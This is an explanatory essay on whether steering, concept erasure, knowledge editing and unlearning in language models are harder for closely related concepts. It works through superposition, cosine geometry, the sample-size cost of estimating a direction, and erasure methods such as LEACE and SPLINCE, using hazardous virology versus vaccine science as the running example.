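# Is steering between closely related concepts harder than steering between distant ones?

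## What do steering, erasure, editing and unlearning do, and what would "harder" mean?

Steering, concept erasure, knowledge editing and unlearning change what a trained AI model produces by acting on its internals. Some act on the numbers the model computes while it runs, and others act on its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers use them to shift a chatbot's tone, correct an outdated fact, stop an image generator from imitating a living artist, or remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release. In nearly all of these uses, something close to the target must stay unchanged.

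Suppose a developer wants to remove hazardous virology from a language model, such as methods for making a pathogen more transmissible, but keep vaccine science. Both subjects deal with how viruses enter cells, multiply and provoke immunity, and they share much of their vocabulary. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports an early attempt on a small model, Zephyr-7B. It introduced a multiple-choice test as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, but accuracy on introductory virology, which nobody had set out to remove, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, close to chance.

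Whether concepts with many close neighbors are generally harder to change cleanly than isolated ones depends on what "harder" and "close" mean. Researchers use both words in several senses.

### Directions inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so we can measure distances and angles between activations.

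Most of the methods below assume that a concept has a direction in this space, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Braun (2025) reviews the evidence in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and judges that the strong form of this assumption, in which nearly every feature has such a direction, is almost certainly false for current language models. A weaker form, in which some features approximately have such a direction, has plenty of support and is often enough for steering.

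The standard measure of how far two directions agree is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If two concept directions are perpendicular, a push along one doesn't change the reading along the other. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, a push of length 1 along one moves the reading along the other by 0.6. We should expect some overlap, partly because models store more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition.

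Researchers detect a concept in a model's activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe learns one direction, takes the dot product of each activation with it and converts the result into a probability. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses that direction to generate text.

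### How to build and add a steering vector

The usual recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. Braun applied it to 36 behaviours, among them a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones, and it goes like this:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour. Both contain the question whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week; one ends with the impatient answer, the other with the patient one.
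2. Run the model on both and record the activation at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Average the activations of the impatient answers, average those of the patient answers, and subtract. With N pairs, the vector is v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).
4. While the model writes, replace each activation a at that layer with a + λv, where λ sets the strength and a negative λ pushes the other way.

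The recipe is old by the standards of the field and still in use: *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the same formula.

A steering vector depends heavily on the texts used as negative examples, those without the concept. *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), built each vector from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without. The negative examples were ordinary answers to random instructions, and were the same for every concept. A vector built this way separates a concept from text in general. For hazardous virology, it would include whatever distinguishes biology from recipes and tax advice, which vaccine science shares. To separate hazardous virology from vaccine science, a developer would do better to use vaccine texts as negative examples. *AXBENCH* did include "hard negatives", texts that use a related word in a different sense, but only to test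 whether a method could detect the concept, not to build the vectors.

### What each method changes, and what counts as success

Steering changes a model's activations for one run, and removing the steering vector restores the original model. Wu and colleagues score each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it expresses the concept, still addresses the instruction and is fluent. They then take the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero.

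Concept erasure aims to stop anyone from reading a concept out of a model or getting the model to produce it. The lightest version subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the concept direction at run time. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) set a stricter goal, a lasting change to the weights that also withstands attempts to recover the knowledge. They tested 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to the Second World War. Success meant accuracy near 25% on four-option questions about the concept, with accuracy preserved on similar subjects (for Harry Potter, other famous fantasy novels) and on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

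Knowledge editing permanently changes a model's weights so that it states one fact differently, such as the name of a country's new president. The edit succeeds if the model gives the new name, even when the question is rephrased, and its answers about other countries' presidents stay the same. Editing and steering can overlap. For example, Braun describes work by Hernandez and colleagues, who edited facts by adding learned "fact encodings" to the activations.

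Unlearning is further training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model's weights. It needs a forget set of examples of what to remove, and usually a retain set of examples of what to keep. The training objective in *The WMDP Benchmark* has one term that disrupts the model's activations on the forget set and another that penalises any change to them on the retain set. For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers behind the test questions. The researchers also compiled a retain set of general biology papers, but they found that the method worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, so they used Wikipedia text instead. As a result, nothing in the training specifically protected virology. The collapse in virology may be due as much to that choice as to how close virology is to the knowledge being removed.

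### Four meanings of "harder"

An intervention has low efficacy when it produces little of the intended change. This can happen even when no closely related concept interferes. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering toward a continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while steering on parity-related concepts typically changed it by less than 0.01. Some concepts were present in the activations, but along directions that had little effect on which word the model produced.

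Low specificity is a different problem, in which an intervention changes other things along with its target. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and found that stronger steering generally increased both efficacy and side effects. No activation steering method was more effective than a well-made prompt without also doing more damage. However, the study measured damage to things like fluency, exam knowledge and safety, and a method could do well on all of these and still change a neighbouring concept. Detecting such changes requires a test of the neighbouring concepts themselves. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) includes such a test for mathematics. The researchers run the unsteered model on the steered text and measure how far its activations have moved along the vectors of 136 concepts.

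Efficacy and specificity don't necessarily change together. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B from one concept to another, then applied the same intervention to inputs about a third concept at the same level of the same hierarchy and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Method | Intended change | Third-concept answers spoiled |
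|---|---|---|
| LHE | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Input averaging | 0.16 | 0.06 |

LHE and the support vector machine do nearly the same harm to the bystander, but they differ widely in how effectively they change the target. Input averaging appears to do little harm mostly because it has little effect overall.

"Harder" can also mean that estimating the right direction takes more data. Braun drew random subsets from 500 pairs of activations and compared each subset's vector with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 150 pairs gave one above 0.95. These figures are somewhat inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. Behaviours that steered badly also tended to need more pairs before the vector stabilised.

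Finally, success may be difficult to verify. The ideal comparison for unlearning is a model that never saw the forget set, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining a modern language model for this purpose is computationally infeasible. Researchers use proxies instead, and these give conflicting results. After Suslik and colleagues applied RMU, the unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark*, to the small model Gemma-2-2B, the model correctly answered 7.3% of open-ended questions about the erased concepts but 43.4% of the multiple-choice ones, well above chance. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many harsher tests put new information into the model, so researchers can't tell whether a recovered answer survived unlearning or came from the test.

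Tests can also miss damage. In one case study, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) found promotional content and occasional hate speech that scores based on a single answer token did not detect. Close neighbours, unlike distant ones, also make it harder to verify that a fact has been erased. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a fact that looks erased can still be inferred from related knowledge left in the model.

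### Why a short push can be imprecise

Steering from one concept to a closely related one takes only a small push. If side effects grow with the size of the push, it should disturb the rest of the model less than a push between distant concepts would. The push may still point in the wrong direction.

Take N independent examples of each concept. The activations of each concept form a cloud, and the total variance of a cloud is the average squared distance of its points from its centre. Call the two totals T₁ and T₂, and let d be the true difference between the centres. The expected squared error of the estimated difference is (T₁ + T₂)/N. Relative to the length of the push itself, the squared error is

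(T₁ + T₂) / (N ‖d‖²)

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the related result that the variance of a difference-of-means vector falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures signal-to-noise as ‖d‖²/(T₁ + T₂), which is the inverse of the same ratio without the N.

Suppose T₁ + T₂ is 200 and N is 50, so the typical error is 2 units long. If the other concept lies 20 units away, the error is a tenth as long as the push, and the estimated direction is off by about 6 degrees. If it lies 2 units away, the error is as long as the push, and the estimated direction is off by about 45 degrees, because a random error in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The closer concept therefore takes a shorter push to reach, but the developer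 would need 5,000 examples of each concept instead of 50 to get the error in direction back to 6 degrees.

The numbers are invented, and they depend on both clouds keeping the same width as their centres move closer together, which may not happen. Matched pairs, like the two answers about the 10 dollars, share almost everything except the behaviour, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the noise.

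### Three meanings of "close"

Two subjects are close in meaning if people judge them similar, or if their text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes for passages, are near each other. Hazardous virology and vaccine science are close in this sense.

Two concepts can be close in direction, meaning that their concept directions inside a particular model have a high cosine similarity. Human judgement is an uncertain guide to this. Braun mentions a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering a model toward positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and few people would have guessed that positive sentiment and refusal were related. A low cosine similarity is also only weak evidence that two concepts are far apart, because two vectors for the same concept can have a low similarity too. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt,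 and the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

Two concepts can also be stored in the same weights, so changing the weights behind one alters the other. The token embeddings that Suslik and colleagues edit are the easiest example to picture. Each token has its own row of weights, which turns it into a vector before the first layer. Texts on hazardous virology and on vaccines both use the row for "virus", but so do texts on computer viruses, even though their subject isn't biology.

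Two concepts can be close in meaning, in direction or in weights. The distinction matters because experimenters usually measure only one of these and often just call the concepts "related". For example, if an experimenter picks neighbouring concepts with a text embedding and finds no extra damage among them, that result is about closeness in meaning and may not apply to closeness in direction or weights.

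## Why do related concepts lie close together inside a model?

A model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so many of its concept directions must overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary alone has more than 128,000 tokens, but whose activation space can hold at most 4,096 perpendicular directions.

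Overlap has a cost. Suppose an activation h is a sum of concept directions vᵢ of length 1, each multiplied by a strength aᵢ. Reading concept j with a dot product gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the strength of concept j. The sum is interference from the other concepts in the text, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with j.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied interference in small networks trained on artificial features, most of which were absent from any given input. Because few features are active at once, there is little interference, and the network can filter out what remains with a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. This suits features that point in opposite directions, because when one is present, the reading for the other becomes negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. It works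 as long as the two seldom occur together, since they cancel when both are present. In real language models, related features cluster, although a network should keep them as far apart as any others if interference were always noise.

### When overlap helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) attributes the clusters to correlation. The simplest case is two words that always appear together. A model can give both words the same vector, with length 1/√2. When the words appear, the reading for each gets ½ from its own vector and ½ from the other's, which adds up to the correct value of 1. The two words then need one dimension instead of two, and the total squared length of their vectors is 1 instead of 2. But if one word appears alone, both get a reading of ½.

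The same holds for larger groups of features. If the variation among d features fits into a smaller number of dimensions, m, a network can reconstruct them all with weights whose total squared length is m. If each feature had its own direction of length 1, the total would be about d. Many networks, including language models, are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the solution with the smaller total.

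To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles into about 1.6 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The features were the words themselves, so the researchers could read each word's direction directly from the weights.

An autoencoder was trained on 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, as the months of the year are. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features' directions in a ring too. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made them all perpendicular. So the same data can produce neighbouring, opposite or perpendicular directions, depending on how many dimensions the network has.

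On the Wikipedia text, an autoencoder with 200 dimensions grouped words into clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. "Christmas" lay near "December", and the autoencoder needed context such as "December" to reconstruct it well. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructed it at a strength of about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out chunks that contained "Christmas", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Christmas", a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false signal for it. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames depended on context even more, and the autoencoder could barely reconstruct them alone.

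The autoencoder placed even badly reconstructed words near related ones. Among the science words, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed their own subgroups, although many of those words were only partly recoverable. A direction can therefore capture a concept's general topic without separating the concept well from related ones. If language models do the same, a rare technical concept, such as one method for altering a virus, may lie close to related concepts because the model barely distinguishes them.

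But correlation doesn't always give concepts similar directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained a network to decide which of seven classes had the most evidence, using only two dimensions. When they correlated the classes in pairs, the network learned perpendicular directions for the two classes in each pair. The difference probably comes from the task. Choosing between two classes goes wrong if evidence for one counts toward the other, whereas an autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input. The argument of Prieto and colleagues also depends on a few broad patterns shared by many words, which isolated pairs lack.

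A language model has to do some of both, so neither experiment shows what it will do. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words it had seen so far, which is also a kind of reconstruction.

### How close are neighbours in real models?

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the vectors formed families much like those people recognise. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the work on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without chat training. Claude wrote 1,200 stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over each emotion's stories at layer 31 of 46, subtracted the average for all 171 emotions, and then removed the main directions of variation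 in emotionally neutral dialogues.

In Gemma, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987, an angle of about 9 degrees. The similarity was 0.977 for "joyful" and "happy" and 0.965 for "compassionate" and "empathetic". Gemma's families of joy, anger and fear matched Claude's most closely, while the borders between other families shifted. In both models, the axis that explained the most variance, about 27%, ran from negative to positive emotions.

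Hollowell also checked where the vectors activated in text from other sources. Pairs with similar vectors tended to activate on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 across all pairs. This is partly expected, since two similar directions give similar readings on almost any text. Near-synonyms for low-energy negative feelings were an exception, because they had close vectors but tended to occur one at a time. Concepts can evidently end up close without appearing together. Appearing in similar contexts may be enough, because a compressed representation keeps the context they share and loses some of the difference between them.

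Related languages also lie close together. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, built a vector for each of 19 languages in Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting the average activation on English sentences from the average activation on their translations. At layer 10, Hindi and Urdu had a cosine similarity of 0.976, and Catalan and Galician 0.973. Ancestry wasn't the only influence, though, since Bulgarian and Greek, which belong to different branches of Indo-European, had a similarity of 0.959.

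### Parents, children and siblings

Many close concepts are siblings, meaning two kinds of the same thing. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed that models represent what siblings share separately from what distinguishes them. In their account, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it that distinguishes birds from other animals. They reason that steering from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the model talks about without changing how likely it is to talk about an animal at all.

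Write bird = animal + b and fish = animal + f, with b and f both perpendicular to "animal". The push from one to the other is

fish − bird = f − b

and "animal" drops out. Suppose "animal" has length 3, while b and f have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarity between "bird" and "fish" is then 9/10, yet the push between them doesn't move the reading for "animal" at all. Two siblings can have a high cosine similarity and still be cleanly separable from their parent, provided the developer pushes along the difference. Subtracting the whole "bird" vector would lower the "animal" reading too.

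The account gives less assurance that steering between two sibling concepts will leave the other siblings unchanged. It represents a set of siblings such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish as the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron, in which no corner is a mixture of the others. The corners needn't be equally spaced, so a push from "bird" to "fish" can also change the reading for "mammal". That reading stays the same only if "bird" and "fish" overlap equally with "mammal".

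Park and colleagues tested the account on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of categories. They used the unembedding vectors, one per token, which convert the model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* notes that this limits the method to single-token concepts and the final layer. Most steering happens in the middle layers, and a concept like hazardous virology takes more than one token.

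Researchers also dispute what the perpendicular angles mean. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that they appear practically everywhere, including among concepts with no real hierarchy. The longer version of this critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, explains how the way the vectors are prepared could produce them. Park and colleagues subtract the average token vector and rescale the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, two random tokens will then typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

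Park replied that high dimensionality alone didn't explain the result, but found that nonsense concepts gave right angles too. One such "child" was {dog, sandwich, running}, and its "parent" contained the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". This can happen if the word vectors are perpendicular with length 1 and a concept's vector is the average of its words. The dot product of child and parent is then 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6, and the dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6, so the child minus the parent is exactly perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words mean. To separate meaning from this effect, Park split the words used to estimate the vectors, so that a child's words no longer all belonged to its parent.

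Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a different explanation. They assume only that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, which they confirmed in text. A model built from those statistics alone reproduces the pattern in which the part that distinguishes a child concept from its parent is nearly perpendicular to the parent. When they assigned children to the wrong parents, the angles moved well away from 90 degrees, so the geometry does reflect the hierarchy. But it is not evidence that the model uses the hierarchy to prevent changes to a child from affecting its parent, which would need to be tested with a steering experiment.

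Their theory also predicts that a representation with few dimensions will lose fine distinctions before broad ones. The directions with the most variance separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, while those with less variance separate finer ones, such as birds from fish. This fits the autoencoder with 200 dimensions, which placed its science words in roughly the right region before it separated them all.

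### Why a raw cosine misleads

The numbers above can't be compared directly, because cosine similarity depends on the point from which the vectors start. If 171 concepts were all equally far from one another, any two would have a cosine similarity of −1/170, or almost zero, when measured from their common average, as Hollowell measured emotions. If we measured from one of the concepts instead, any two of the others would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because the three would form an equilateral triangle, whose angles are 60 degrees.

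Kirtane and Huang computed each language's vector relative to English, so the vectors may share a large "not English" component. Japanese and Chinese, which are unrelated but share many written characters, had a similarity of 0.854, and Basque and Turkish had a similarity of 0.864. The random vectors used for comparison lack this component, so language vectors can easily be more similar to each other than random vectors are. If two language vectors have equal length, a similarity of 0.854 means the languages are about half as far from each other as from English. By the same calculation, Hindi and Urdu are about a fifth as far from each other as from English.

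Similarity also depends on the layer. Hollowell repeated the emotion measurements on Gemma's token embeddings, before the first layer had run. "Joyful" and "happy" had a similarity of 0.916 there, compared with 0.977 at layer 31, and "afraid" and "scared" had 0.960. At that stage the vectors can only reflect which tokens the stories contain. Claude evidently wrote about being afraid and being scared in much the same words, so part of the 0.987 similarity comes from the wording of the stories, and different stories might give a different figure.

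The ranking of which concepts lie closest together is more stable than the similarity values. Kirtane and Huang found the same closest pairs of languages when they built the vectors from exercises instead of translated sentences. In Gemma, an emotion's five nearest neighbours hardly changed between layers 27 and 34, although they overlapped only partly with those in the early layers.

To judge whether 0.987 is high, we need to know how well two vectors for the *same* concept agree. Suppose a researcher builds "afraid" twice, from two independent sets of stories. If the errors are random and all the vectors are about equally noisy, noise lowers the similarity between two concepts by the same factor as it lowers the similarity between two measurements of one concept. So

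similarity without noise ≈ similarity between the two concepts / similarity between two measurements of one concept

If two "afraid" vectors computed from different sets of stories have a similarity of 0.99, the corrected similarity of "afraid" and "scared" is about 0.997, and the two are hard to tell apart. If the "afraid" vectors have a similarity of 0.9999, almost all of the 9-degree angle between "afraid" and "scared" is real. Hollowell compared vectors computed at two levels of numerical precision and found similarities of at least 0.9998, but this only shows that rounding has little effect, and the choice of stories could still matter.

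Braun's vectors from different types of prompt showed that the choice of text can matter far more than rounding. If two vectors for the same concept have a similarity of only 0.7, then a similarity of 0.7 between vectors for two different concepts is no evidence that the concepts differ.

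## What does geometry alone predict about separating two close concepts?

Suppose a developer knows the exact directions of two concepts, a for vaccine science, which should stay, and b for hazardous virology, which should be removed. Each direction has length 1, and their cosine similarity is r. Three values of r show how the problem changes: 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), 0.9 (26 degrees) and 0.99 (8 degrees). The directions for "afraid" and "scared" in Gemma are about as close as those in the last case.

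### Changing one concept without the other

Adding a to an activation raises the reading for a by 1 and the reading for b by r. At r = 0.99, steering toward vaccine science raises the reading for hazardous virology almost as much as the one for vaccine science. To leave the reading for b unchanged, the developer could push along a − rb, the part of a perpendicular to b. That part has length √(1 − r²), which is 0.14 at r = 0.99, so raising the reading for a by 1 this way takes a push of length 1/√(1 − r²), or 7.1.

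Removal runs into the same numbers. The simplest edit subtracts the part of an activation h that lies along b:

h − (b · h) b

This turns a into a − rb, which shortens the vaccine science vector from 1 to 0.87 at r = 0.5, 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.14 at r = 0.99. The loss is larger for later layers that still read along the original a, because their reading drops from 1 to 1 − r², which is 0.75, 0.19 and 0.02 for the same values of r.

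Other linear maps can delete b and keep a exactly, but they have a cost. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that any such map must amplify some direction by at least 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.15, 2.3 or 7.1 in the three cases. The proof is short. Write a as rb + √(1 − r²) s, where s is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to b. The map P sends b to zero and a to itself, so

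a = P a = √(1 − r²) P s

Since a has length 1, P s must have length 1/√(1 − r²). This is because the map has to rebuild all of vaccine science from the small part that hazardous virology doesn't share. The map lengthens anything else that lies along s by the same factor, including noise or part of a third concept. At r = 0.99, that noise or overlap becomes a false signal for vaccine science 7.1 times as long as the original.

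A developer could limit the amplification by accepting an imperfect edit. Let δ be the length of the error in a, ε the length of b that remains, and K the largest amplification the developer allows. Samanta and colleagues show that, for positive r,

δ + rε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − r²)

With K = 2 and r = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.72. An edit that preserves vaccine science perfectly must leave at least 73% of the length of the hazardous virology direction. At r = 0.9 the minimum falls to 14%. At r = 0.5 the limit on amplification has no effect, because a perfect edit needs only 1.15.

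### Learning the difference from examples

In practice the developer has to estimate the directions. The relative squared error from the first section, (T₁ + T₂)/(N‖d‖²), depends on the noise T₁ + T₂, the number of examples N and the distance ‖d‖ between the two concepts' centres. If the centres lie at a and b, then

‖a − b‖² = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

and the relative squared error is (T₁ + T₂)/(2N(1 − r)). With fixed noise, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − r). If 100 examples of each concept are enough at r = 0.5, the developer needs 500 at r = 0.9 and 5,000 at r = 0.99. Matched pairs of texts, which cancel much of the noise, can reduce this number a lot.

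| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the reading for b after adding a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Length of a after perpendicular removal of b | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Least amplification if a map deletes b and keeps a | 1.15 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Distance from a to b | 1 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Examples needed, relative to r = 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

### When closeness helps

The distances in the table also support the opposite prediction. A developer who wants to turn b into a, rather than change one and hold the other still, can add a − b. The closer the concepts are, the shorter this push is, and it doesn't touch what they share. The shared part lies along a + b, and

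(a + b) · (a − b) = a · a − b · b = 0

because both vectors have length 1. Pushing from hazardous virology to vaccine science would therefore leave the reading for their common subject, viruses, where it was. If the vectors had different lengths, the push would change the shared part somewhat.

A short push also limits the harm to other concepts. For any third direction c of length 1, adding a − b changes the reading along c by c · (a − b), which can't exceed the length of a − b. At r = 0.99, no other concept's reading can move by more than about 0.14. Some recipes lose this advantage by rescaling the steering vector to length 1. The push is then about seven times as long as needed and carries the activation far past the target.

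A vector built against a neutral baseline works less well here. We can split it into a shared part and a distinguishing part:

a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

The shared part accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the squared length, which is 75% at r = 0.5, 95% at r = 0.9 and 99.5% at r = 0.99. At r = 0.99, a vector for vaccine science built from vaccine texts and ordinary answers, as in *AXBENCH*, is almost entirely a vector for virology in general. Adding it might work well enough to move a text about cooking toward vaccines, but it would do little to move a text from hazardous virology to vaccines.

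So closeness should make it harder to remove one concept without affecting the other, but easier to replace one with the other, provided the developer has enough examples to find the difference between them.

### What LEACE guarantees

These calculations treat all directions in activation space alike, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an erasure method can take advantage of this. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can detect a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same with the concept as without it. Its method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the two averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations.

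For a concept that is either present or absent, the LEACE formula reduces to

x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Here x is an activation, μ is the average activation and c is the concept's difference of means. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The fraction measures how much of the concept x contains, and gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely. LEACE then subtracts that amount of c. If the activations varied equally in every direction, this would be the perpendicular projection from before.

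LEACE's effect therefore depends on the cosine similarity after whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. This can differ greatly from the raw cosine similarity. Suppose a and b have r = 0.99, and activations vary ten times as widely along the shared direction, a + b, as along the difference, a − b. Whitening shrinks the shared part tenfold relative to the difference, so the cosine similarity falls from 0.99 to 0.33. After LEACE removes b, a keeps 94% of its length in the whitened space, and a newly trained linear probe could still detect it well. If activations varied most along the difference instead, whitening would raise the cosine similarity above 0.99.

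The amplification of 7.1 is a worst case, and it does little harm if few activations have a large component along the direction that the map amplifies. The developer can infer from a raw cosine similarity of 0.99 that damage is possible, but not how much to expect.

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with SAL, an older method that gives the same guarantee but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. They removed information about parts of speech at every layer of Meta's early LLaMA 7B model. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions instead left it at 0.69. Some of the increase must come from losing the parts of speech, which a language model needs, but the gap between the two methods suggests that SAL also damaged much other information. In a milder test, they removed gender from the BERT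 language model's representations of short biographies, and the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a more flexible one may still find the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, in general, nobody can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information. They also wanted to see tests on concepts much narrower than parts of speech, and hazardous virology is one such concept.

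The guarantee also holds only for the activations used to compute the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a difference between the averages remains on new data. When the original signal is strong, the squared length of this difference in the whitened space grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, but doesn't depend on how strong the signal is.

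Most importantly for close concepts, LEACE does not take into account which neighbouring concepts should be preserved. Even when it changes representations only slightly on average, it can badly damage a neighbouring concept, especially one that accounts for little of the overall variation.

### Protecting a chosen neighbour

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint for this. Their method, which they call SPLICE and later papers call SPLINCE, removes one concept as LEACE does, but also preserves the exact covariance between the activations and a second label. In our example, it deletes b and keeps a. It therefore has the drawback of amplification, now measured in the whitened space, and it has no solution if the two directions coincide there.

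Holstege and colleagues tested it on two kinds of gender information in Llama models. "Plumber" suggests a man by stereotype, while "waiter", as opposed to "waitress", refers to a man by definition. They wanted to remove the stereotype and keep the definition. They scored each profession on both, and measured how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she".

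Both methods practically eliminated the effect of the stereotype score, which had multiplied the odds by between 3.6 and 4.0. Afterwards the figure was between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means no effect. The effect of the factual score should have stayed the same:

| Model | Original | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
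| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE always left a stronger factual effect than LEACE, but it didn't keep the effect at its original strength. In both Llama 2 models the effect rose by more than half, and LEACE left it closer to the original. In Llama 3 8B it fell by almost a third. So preserving a covariance exactly doesn't ensure that the model's behaviour stays the same. Holstege and colleagues also acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort the activations and sometimes fails in the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

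A linear classifier retrained on the edited activations without penalising large weights provably makes the same predictions after LEACE as after SPLINCE. This is because both methods delete the same direction and so lose the same linear information. SPLINCE only arranges what remains so that the existing model can still use it. This is useful for a language model because it avoids retraining the later layers after every edit, but SPLINCE can't recover any information about vaccine science that was lost with the deleted direction.

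### When the concepts occur together

Close concepts often occur in the same texts, which makes them hard to separate even if their directions are far apart. A study by He and colleagues illustrates this with chest X-rays. A hospital wants to share a model's representations of its X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. It also wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. In the study's data, about 88% of X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

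A score that is 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else averages 0.88 among patients with tubes and 0.11 among the rest, so it partly predicts who has a tube. An eraser like LEACE has to make the two averages equal. To keep the diagnoses as well separated as before, it must lower the scores of patients with tubes by 0.77 relative to patients without tubes who have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can then tell from the score whether that patient has a tube.

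He and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When two labels are associated, an edit that hides one from every linear classifier must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave a trace of the hidden label among cases with the same value of the other label. SPLINCE keeps the signal, so it leaves the trace. Their method removes only the tube-related differences between patients with the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis can still help predict tubes.

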